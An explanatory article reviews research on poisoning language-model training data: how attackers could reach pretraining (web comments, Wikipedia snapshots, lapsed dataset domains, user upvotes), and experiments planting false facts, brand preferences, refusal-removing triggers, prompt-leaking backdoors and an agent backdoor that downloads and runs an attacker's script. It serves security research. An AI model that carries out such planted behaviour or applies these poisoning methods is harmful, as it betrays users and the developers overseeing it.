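# Can poisoned training data change a language model's values?

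## Poisoned training data and what it could change

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit the examples it receives, and further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The examples contain trillions of words, far more than anyone could read. In data poisoning, an attacker takes advantage of this by adding or altering examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

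Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces its use against modern neural networks to image recognition, where researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures and caused a classifier to misread signs. The review covers 65 papers on language models and separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself and hands over a finished model. A data poisoner controls only some of the training text and cannot control how the developer uses it.

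Assistants answer factual questions, refuse some requests, recommend one thing over another and, increasingly, act on users' behalf. Someone who poisons an assistant's training data might hope to change any of these behaviors, whereas poisoning a classifier can only make it give wrong labels.

### The stages of training and who can reach them

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, which most companies keep private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for one family of models.

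Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. About 76% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers and computer code. Midtraining followed, using 100 billion tokens of selected material with a lot of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. After that, a short stage trained the model to handle long documents.

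Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Some developers train the model directly on these pairs, as the Olmo team did. Others first use human comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then use its scores to train the assistant. In reinforcement learning, the last step for Olmo 3, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces whatever scores well.

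Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data, but most of what people publish never gets in. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would survive a similar pipeline. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages, so nothing was published. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and the filters passed 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a page from the crawl a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the training corpus, so an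 attacker would have to try roughly 77,000 pages to insert 100 poisoned documents. The real number is probably higher, because some sites that display comments require a login to post one. Planted advertisements did worse than comments because their content never appeared in the scraped text.

Attackers can poison training data through Wikipedia even though volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Dataset builders download snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule, instead of crawling the live site. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot, however fast an editor removes it from the site. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used past snapshots to work out how closely an outsider could predict when each article would be copied (usually to within half an hour), and 18 months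 of edit history to work out how long reversions take. From these, they estimated that an attacker could get altered text into about 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

The team calculated this figure without editing any articles. It ignores limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses, so the team expected a real attacker to achieve less. It also assumes only one attempt per article, which pushes the estimate down. The same method gave figures from 0.95% to 25.3% for other languages. The team told Wikimedia researchers before publishing and proposed, among other remedies, holding back each snapshot long enough to include editors' corrections.

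How much poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia matters depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used a corpus that was 4.3% Wikipedia, so the poisoned part would be a little under 0.3% of the whole. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04% of the tokens, so it would be less than 0.003%. But 3% of Olmo 3's midtraining data consists of questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages, and a further 5.9% is similar material from Reddit. This kind of rewriting is a partial defence at best. When Graf and colleagues applied it to planted text, it removed unnatural-looking poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a belief survived.

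People who publish open datasets can poison training data more directly. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, and a developer who uses one trains on whatever its author put there. Some datasets contain only lists of web addresses, so a stranger can change what developers download by buying an address after its owner lets it lapse. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each list they examined, most of them lists of images. They searched two of these datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis of attacks on coding agents, still names both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, as threats.

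Commercial developers draw on a similar mixture. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists Common Crawl, data from GitHub and Hugging Face, private datasets from third parties, pages from the company's own crawler, text that other models wrote, feedback and chats from users who allow it, and data from employees' use of internal models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds crowd workers from outside platforms, whose tasks include choosing preferred answers. The two documents show that contractors, users and staff all contribute to the data, but neither gives any reason to think that someone has tampered with it.

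A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples or marks preferences contributes to a much smaller dataset than a web author does, so each bad entry has more influence. But developers also check this data more carefully, which is why Zhang and colleagues regard post-training attacks as stronger but less practical. Users can vote on answers but cannot write them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who coaxes a model into sometimes producing a false statement and upvotes it whenever it appears. Training on those votes changed the facts that a model with 7 billion parameters (small by current standards) gave in its answers, and made its code less secure. However, the poisoned examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000, a share that one user of a popular product could hardly reach. An insider with access to the training files can alter the data directly.

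### Facts and dispositions

A disposition is a lasting tendency in what a model does, such as refusing certain requests, favouring someone or deceiving. A fact here means any claim the model makes about the world, true or false. People usually use "values" to mean a set of a model's dispositions. Researchers call that set a persona when it forms a recognisable character across many unrelated prompts.

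"California is larger than Texas" is clearly a factual claim rather than a value. Anyone can check in an atlas that it is false, and a model that asserts it may be otherwise normal. False claims of fact can cause harm, but they can be corrected with accurate information.

The claim "HP printers are better than Epson's" is harder to classify because it is partly factual, since printers do differ in reliability and running costs, and partly favouritism towards a company. Both examples come from the pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who treat them as two varieties of one attack on a model's beliefs. The classification depends largely on how far the change spreads. If the model prefers HP only when someone asks it to compare the two brands, it has learned something close to a false fact. If it also steers a user with no brand in mind towards HP, or buys HP when left to order office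 supplies, it has acquired a tendency to serve one party's interest, which showing it test results might not correct.

Poisoning can also make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The model need not hold any false belief. Its knowledge of chemistry and its ability to recognise a dangerous question may be the same as before, with only its response changed. Correct information would not fix this, so compliance is clearly a disposition rather than a belief. A rough test for doubtful cases is whether the behaviour would stop if the model had the right information.

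A model's description of its own values is also a product of training, so it may not match how the model behaves. Poisoned examples may teach a model to call itself honest without changing its conduct, or change its conduct without changing how it describes itself. The second result would help an attacker, because asking the model about its values would not reveal the change. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports interviews with the model and audits of its behaviour in separate chapters. In the interviews, the concern the model expressed most often was that its reports about itself might be unreliable because training had shaped them. It endorsed its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out its intended values, slightly more than its predecessor Mythos 5 did, but in the audits it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Results from one model don't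 establish how often self-descriptions and behaviour differ, but they are a reason to measure both.

### Triggers and doses

Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a phrase, a name or a date. Early triggers were meaningless strings of letters. Fendley and colleagues describe later ones that consist of a writing style or a sentence structure, which a human reader would not notice. A backdoored model can behave normally without its trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger may find nothing wrong.

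An untriggered shift appears on ordinary prompts, so it affects every user who raises the subject, and a tester has a fair chance of noticing it. The printer preference is untriggered even though it depends on a topic, because people asking about printers don't need a secret phrase to see it. The distinction matters for any claim about values, because a model that has become a little more deceptive with everyone has changed its general behavior, while a model that turns harmful only after a codeword otherwise behaves as before.

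Researchers report the amount of poisoned data in two ways. The poison rate is the share of all the data in a training stage that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents. A low rate can still mean a lot of poisoned data, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, the length of several thousand books. Rates also need units, because if 0.1% of documents are poisoned, the share of poisoned tokens may be much lower when those documents are short, as web comments usually are.

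### Measuring a change

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues score each answer from 0 (the behaviour is absent) to 1 (fully present) and define the rate as the mean score over all the test prompts. The rate means little without the same test on a clean model, which may also recommend HP half the time. Researchers can repeat the test after further training to see whether the behaviour lasts.

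The simplest test of whether poisoning succeeded is a forced choice, in which the experimenter offers the model two options and records which it picks or rates as more probable. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave a sentence favouring the planted answer a higher probability than one favouring its rival. Any difference in probability is enough under this rule, so a success may be a slight lean that few users would notice. Hillel and colleagues likewise gave their model a correct and a poisoned answer to choose between.

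An experimenter can study a model's dispositions by asking it to choose between two actions instead of two answers. For example, an assistant finds an error in work it has already delivered and must either tell the client or keep quiet. This choice is closer to actual behavior than a question about honesty would be. But it is still hypothetical, and it doesn't show whether the model would have thought of hiding the error if nobody had offered the option.

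Free-form answers avoid that problem, but thousands of them have to be scored, usually by a second language model that follows written criteria. Hillel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and checked a large sample of its verdicts by hand. In the final check, people agreed with every verdict, but the researchers had already used earlier inconsistencies to improve the judge's instructions. It is also fairly easy to decide whether an answer repeats a known falsehood. Two careful people may disagree about whether an answer is manipulative or subtly favours one side, and a judge model's score then depends heavily on how the experimenter worded the criteria.

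## One poisoned pretraining corpus: false facts, product preferences and refusals

Early experiments on poisoning large language models mostly added the bad data during fine-tuning, because pretraining costs far more. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the first experiment that poisoned only the pretraining data and then used clean data to turn the model into an assistant. They tried to plant false facts, product preferences, a failure to refuse and two simpler behaviours, using the same kinds of model and the same dose of poisoned data each time. Few other experiments compare facts and dispositions so directly, although the models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

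The team trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the code and data of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. In the poisoned runs, 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, came from the simulated attacker and were placed at random positions in the data. The team then trained every model further with fine-tuning and preference learning, on clean data chosen for helpfulness and safety. They trained a separate set of models for each of the four attacks.

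All the poison consisted of invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with special formatting called a chat template, and an outsider cannot know which template a future model will use. The team therefore wrote the poison in the templates of five existing models and used a different one for its own assistants. To succeed, a planted behaviour had to carry over to a template that did not appear in the poison.

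### Gibberish and leaked prompts

The simplest attack taught models to answer with random characters whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. A publisher might want this to stop chatbots from using its web pages. After all the clean training, the trigger still produced gibberish almost every time. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on the same measure. This was the only attack that Zhang and colleagues repeated at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is one token in 100,000.

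Another set of models learned to repeat the user's prompt when the trigger followed it. Companies often put confidential instructions in an assistant's prompt, and an attacker could use this backdoor to steal them. The team measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the answer, taking the best of up to ten attempts, and compared this with how much a hand-written request could extract from a clean model. The backdoor recovered less than the hand-written request in the smallest model and more in the larger ones.

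These two results show that clean post-training does not automatically remove something a model learned in pretraining. They have little bearing on values, because copying text and producing random characters are simple operations that stay the same whatever the user asks.

### False facts and favoured products

The attack on beliefs had no trigger. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as Citroën and Renault, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the heights of Mont Blanc and Mount Everest. The poison favoured one product in each pair, chosen by coin toss, and always gave the wrong answer to the factual comparisons. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with an answer for each side. The team used 40 of these questions in the poison and kept the other ten for testing.

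In the factual comparisons, the poisoned models gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one more often than clean models did. In the product comparisons, they consistently favoured the promoted brand more often. Both differences remained after fine-tuning and preference training. Zhang and colleagues plotted the increases on scales that end at 25 percentage points and gave no exact figures, so the net share of comparisons that poisoning reversed was at most about a quarter. They did not claim that either kind of belief was easier to plant.

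The paper's sample answers show more clearly what the models had learned. Before post-training, a 7-billion-parameter model asked about high-volume printing described Epson's printers as capable but recommended HP, citing print quality, paper handling and ink. After post-training, a model of the same size answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both states that fit the claim. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the models supported the planted answer in their own words.

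The 0.1% dose was also concentrated in a small set of conversations. Forty questions about each of 100 pairs makes 4,000 short conversations, so filling 100 million tokens means repeating each one hundreds of times. The test questions were new but concerned the same pairs. Nobody tested whether the preference for HP spread beyond direct comparisons with Epson, so the product result could reflect a narrow belief and is not evidence of a general tendency to favour HP.

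### The attempt to remove refusals

Of the four attacks, only the jailbreak directly targeted a disposition. The poisoned data contained conversations in which a user made a harmful request followed by a trigger, and the assistant complied. If the models had learned this pattern, anyone who knew the trigger could have switched off their refusals. After post-training, the team gave the models a standard set of harmful requests with the trigger attached and used an automatic classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe. The poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than the clean ones.

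In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that ordinary safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, unlike in the sleeper agents experiments, where a backdoor planted through fine-tuning outlasted safety training. They withdrew this explanation in the version published at a 2025 conference because they had concluded that the models could not reliably produce the harmful behaviour even before safety training, so safety training had little to remove.

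The revised explanation is plausible. Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer to a question the model may never have seen, which is much harder than copying a prompt. These models had received only a twentieth of the usual training, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size. In one sample from before safety training, a model began to answer a request for a smuggling plan and then drifted into nonsense. The trigger also changed the finished assistants' answers, often making them garbled. A classifier that looks for harmful content may label garbled text safe, so the test could not distinguish a model that still refused from one that tried to comply and failed.

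But the models' weakness can't fully explain the failure, since models of the same size, at the same stage of training, wrote fluent arguments for HP printers. A dose of 0.1% may have been too small for such a varied behaviour, as the team also suggested, but they did not try a higher one. They also published examples instead of success rates from the stage before safety training. Comparing the five sizes doesn't help much either, because average benchmark scores rose only from 47% in the smallest model to 51% in the largest. A fully trained model with the same poison would be a much better test. This failure is weak evidence that refusals are hard to poison through pretraining.

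### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Two years later, a team that included three of the same researchers tried to plant an action instead of a piece of text. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a Chinese family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

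The planted action was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a model that has memorised one fixed command can do new kinds of damage long after training ends.

The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a chat message or a log file. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, without the attacker doing anything.

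They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were fake transcripts in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command, much like the poison in the 2024 experiment. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact, with no conversation format for a filter to recognise.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one attempt. With declarations, 50.9% of individual attempts contained the command. The table gives both measures for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

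| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The team defended the looser count by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for judging security risk, but the rate per attempt better indicates how firmly the model has learned the behaviour, and for the rare string that rate is low. The two measures together also show that success depended heavily on the prompt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only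 10.5% did, so the backdoor worked fairly often on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest.

The attack succeeded more often in larger models on both measures, but results varied widely between runs of the same size. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the looser count, and the best of the smallest models scored higher than the worst of these. All three of the largest models exceeded 87%. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this. Their agents were also primitive, with the 4-billion-parameter models matching the reference command exactly on about 12% of ordinary terminal tasks, whether or not they had been poisoned.

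The team tested lower doses only with the rare string and the largest model, with one run at each dose. By the looser count, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%, probably because of noise. The lowest dose was 2,500 documents. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 1.9 million pages to get that many into a corpus, and nearly 400 million for the full dose. A simpler backdoor may need far fewer documents, since other researchers planted one with 250.

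Clean models never produced the attacker's command. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of terminal tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of their answers to the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. These controls are convincing for the rare string but incomplete for the file paths. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software, which can naturally involve downloading and running a script, while the rare-string prompts deliberately excluded such tasks. This difference may partly explain the file path's higher success rate. The controls also don't show whether a similar setup request with another company's path would have produced the command.

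### A changed value or a conditional action?

The poisoned agent learned to produce one fixed command in one kind of situation, and nothing in the results suggests that it became more hostile to its users or less honest with them elsewhere. Hu and colleagues say they do not know whether planted behaviour would be as durable if it had to adapt to each situation, for example by adding a different security flaw to each program the agent edits.

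The success of declarations suggests that the model may not have needed a bad disposition. The documents described running the command as a normal part of a technical procedure. An agent that absorbed this would be trying to do its job properly, but with a false belief about what the job required. The team favours an explanation of this kind, arguing that clean post-training teaches an agent how to use a terminal but does not correct what it learned about this particular situation. They did not test this directly, for instance by telling the agent that the documents were false and checking whether it stopped running the command.

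The agent study's comparison also suggests that the failed jailbreak of 2024, which used only demonstrations, might have worked better with declarations. However, the agent study did not try to change refusals, and demonstrations had been enough to produce gibberish.

### When a false fact affects a decision

If declarations work by planting a belief, it matters how reliably a model acts on false statements it has learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied continual pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new text. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, making a chosen share of the statements false. For example, a model that had correctly called the rubber object in hockey a puck learned to call it a ball.

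When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. They gave it 27–33% of the time when half the statements were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. The proportion of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models were replacing one answer with another rather than becoming unsure. The percentages of false statements are not comparable with the 0.1% in the other experiments, because the new text contained only statements about the 52 facts, so they measure the balance of false and true statements on a subject.

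A 2025 workshop version of *Layer of Truth* reported that beliefs flip after minimal exposure to poison. The later figures for 10% poison don't support this claim if "minimal" means a small proportion of the data. The claim is more defensible for the amount of text, because preferences began to shift after roughly 100,000 tokens when the data contained only false statements.

Churina and colleagues found that the poisoned models also did worse at commonsense reasoning, but their scores on alignment benchmarks, which test for things like harmless answers, stayed largely intact. This suggests that a model can learn many false facts without a general change in its values, but the evidence is weak because there is little reason to expect a mistake about hockey equipment to make a model more harmful.

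Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether models act on the false facts they learn. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact, and trained matching models on the true versions. Each model then played a guessing game that the training data never mentioned. The game used a board of eight cities, which the model could not see. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a certain group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a city.

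When asked directly, the poisoned models favoured the false capital over the true one 95.8–100% of the time. But in the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. Part of the difference arises because the rule can correct one wrong answer among seven. Yet even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model chose the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models. A model may complete "The capital of France is" with the planted answer but not use that answer when the question is asked in another form.

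Poisoning can also lower a model's accuracy by more than it raises the rate of the planted choice. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, chose the false capital 10.3 points more often after poisoning, but its overall accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule may select a third city, so an attacker who wanted a particular wrong decision would often get a different one.

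A model's decisions also sometimes changed when its direct answers stayed correct. After a smaller dose of 500 statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Further training on the truth restored the direct answers but not the decisions. Correct information may therefore not fully undo a false belief, and an auditor who only asks the model questions could miss the wrong decisions.

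The agent in the previous experiment acted on its poison far more reliably than these models did. A likely reason is that its poison specified the exact action to take. In the capital game, the models had learned only a fact and had to apply it to questions they had never seen.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, mixed into a larger amount of other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

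In 15 of 36 answers, the resulting models said there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers across training runs. Models often repeated the story without the figure of 183, and in a further test the misleading wording produced the claim even when the posts gave the number as 24.

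The models gave this slanted account of who was to blame even when people had not asked about arson, so it is closer to a disposition than naming the wrong capital city is. But it is still a claim about one event, and the experiment did not test whether the models had become quicker to blame arsonists for other fires.

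## Does an attacker need a share of the data or a number of documents?

The two experiments above that trained models from scratch measured the poison as a share of the data, normally 0.1%. That share of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 5.9 billion tokens, and a larger corpus would require more. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, however much clean text surrounds them, then a larger corpus gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because developers who collect more of the web include more places where a stranger can publish.

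In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in their main experiment.

### 250 documents at every size

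The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens per parameter. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each training setup three times with different random seeds.

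The team planted the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team then had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

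The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that a 600-million-parameter model normally received, and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data. The larger model's share was about 22 times smaller, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. It also appeared at a similar point in training, as it did across all the models with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, every model had been trained on about half of its poisoned documents, whatever the size of its corpus.

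Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would still have to post comments on 100,000 to 1 million web pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. They consider this feasible with automated posting.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment was too coarse to establish an exact constant. The minimum could have been just over 100 documents for the smallest corpus, which had 6 billion tokens, and just under 250 for the largest. That increase would still be far smaller than the 43-fold increase a fixed share would have required. Even if the minimum did rise from 100 to 250, and kept growing at the same proportional rate up to Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, an attacker would need only a little over 500 documents.

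A more serious difficulty is that model size and corpus size mostly grew together. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the number of poisoned documents needed could have stayed steady because extra parameters strengthened the poison as much as extra clean data weakened it. The backdoor also worked in the runs that halved or doubled the data without changing the model size, which is some evidence against this explanation. But those runs cover only a fourfold range and go no higher than 40 tokens per parameter, while the original OLMo model with 7 billion parameters trained on roughly 350.

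Earlier work had suggested that larger models learn from poison faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned to comply more with harmful requests and to be more hostile towards Joe Biden, although Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. Model size had no statistically significant effect on learning a backdoor that inserted flaws into code. All the datasets were the same size, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. The smallest dose of poison was 25 examples, or 0.5%.

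### A backdoor that switches language

Souly and colleagues would have preferred to plant a backdoor that removes refusals, but they could not measure one during pretraining. A model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text like any other, so it has no refusals to remove. To test such a backdoor, they would have had to finish every pretraining run and then give each model safety training.

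The researchers chose a behaviour they could observe immediately, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Switching languages is harder to learn than producing gibberish because the model has to continue coherently in German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining.

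The number of poisoned samples mattered most here too. The team varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples. They also started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, so the amount of clean text they had already seen made little difference.

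A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Pythia's batches held 1,024 sequences, so four of them contained about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the poison was concentrated in so few batches. When the team put more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. The team suspects that a model has to make a certain number of adjustments in response to poison, and each batch produces only one adjustment, however much poison it contains. If they are right, each of an attacker's documents has the most effect when the documents are scattered through a huge corpus.

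Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. The team started from models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. How fast the success rate fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the team had only three mixtures to compare and could not say why. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. In a separate run, with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline kept slowing, following a roughly logarithmic curve.

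In that run, clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by testing phrases similar to the trigger. Just after poisoning, such phrases sometimes made the model switch to German. They soon stopped doing so, but the real trigger still worked some of the time.

Training aimed at the behaviour was much more effective. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. These examples taught the reverse of the poison, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted usually cannot choose examples that counter it so well. Poisoning that targets refusals may be an exception, because ordinary safety training already includes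 many harmful requests.

### Refusals and the order of the data

Only the fine-tuning experiments dealt with refusals. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, on harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests that the assistant refused, and poisoned examples, in which the assistant answered a harmful request that had the trigger attached. They then tested whether the model would answer new harmful requests that carried the trigger.

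The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models still refused most harmful requests that came without the trigger. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it. The model also refused 93% of requests that instead included a phrase resembling the trigger.

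The team fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required share drops from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their results about as well, so this one is best treated as a summary of the range they tested.

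GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, although it needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. When the team used poisoned examples to make the same model switch to German, 50 to 90 were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the developer's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves a model's parameters. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Adding 99,000 clean examples had a much smaller effect.

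In the refusal experiment, the team increased only one kind of clean data, the harmless instructions, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so the team did not test whether a developer could weaken the backdoor by adding many more refusals.

The order of the examples mattered a great deal. When all the poison came first and 100,000 harmless examples followed, the success rate fell nearly to zero. When the poison was spread evenly through the clean data, the backdoor was barely weakened, probably because the model kept training on new poisoned examples. An attacker who poisons web pages can't control the order, but a developer can, and post-training data always comes after any poison in the pretraining data.

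Clean data can also weaken an attack when it is mixed in with the poison. In one fine-tuning experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to 500 poisoned ones lowered the attack's success rate once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, but a backdoor planted with 1,500 poisoned examples remained effective with as many as 400,000 clean ones.

### Harder behaviours need more documents

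Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining with so few documents would last through realistic post-training. They also say they did not test complex behaviours, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, and they leave open whether these would need more poisoned data.

Later experiments suggest that 250 documents are not always enough. When Hu and colleagues used that many to plant their download command, the finished agents never produced it at any of the three model sizes. These were single runs, and they don't show whether the models failed to learn the command or lost it in post-training.

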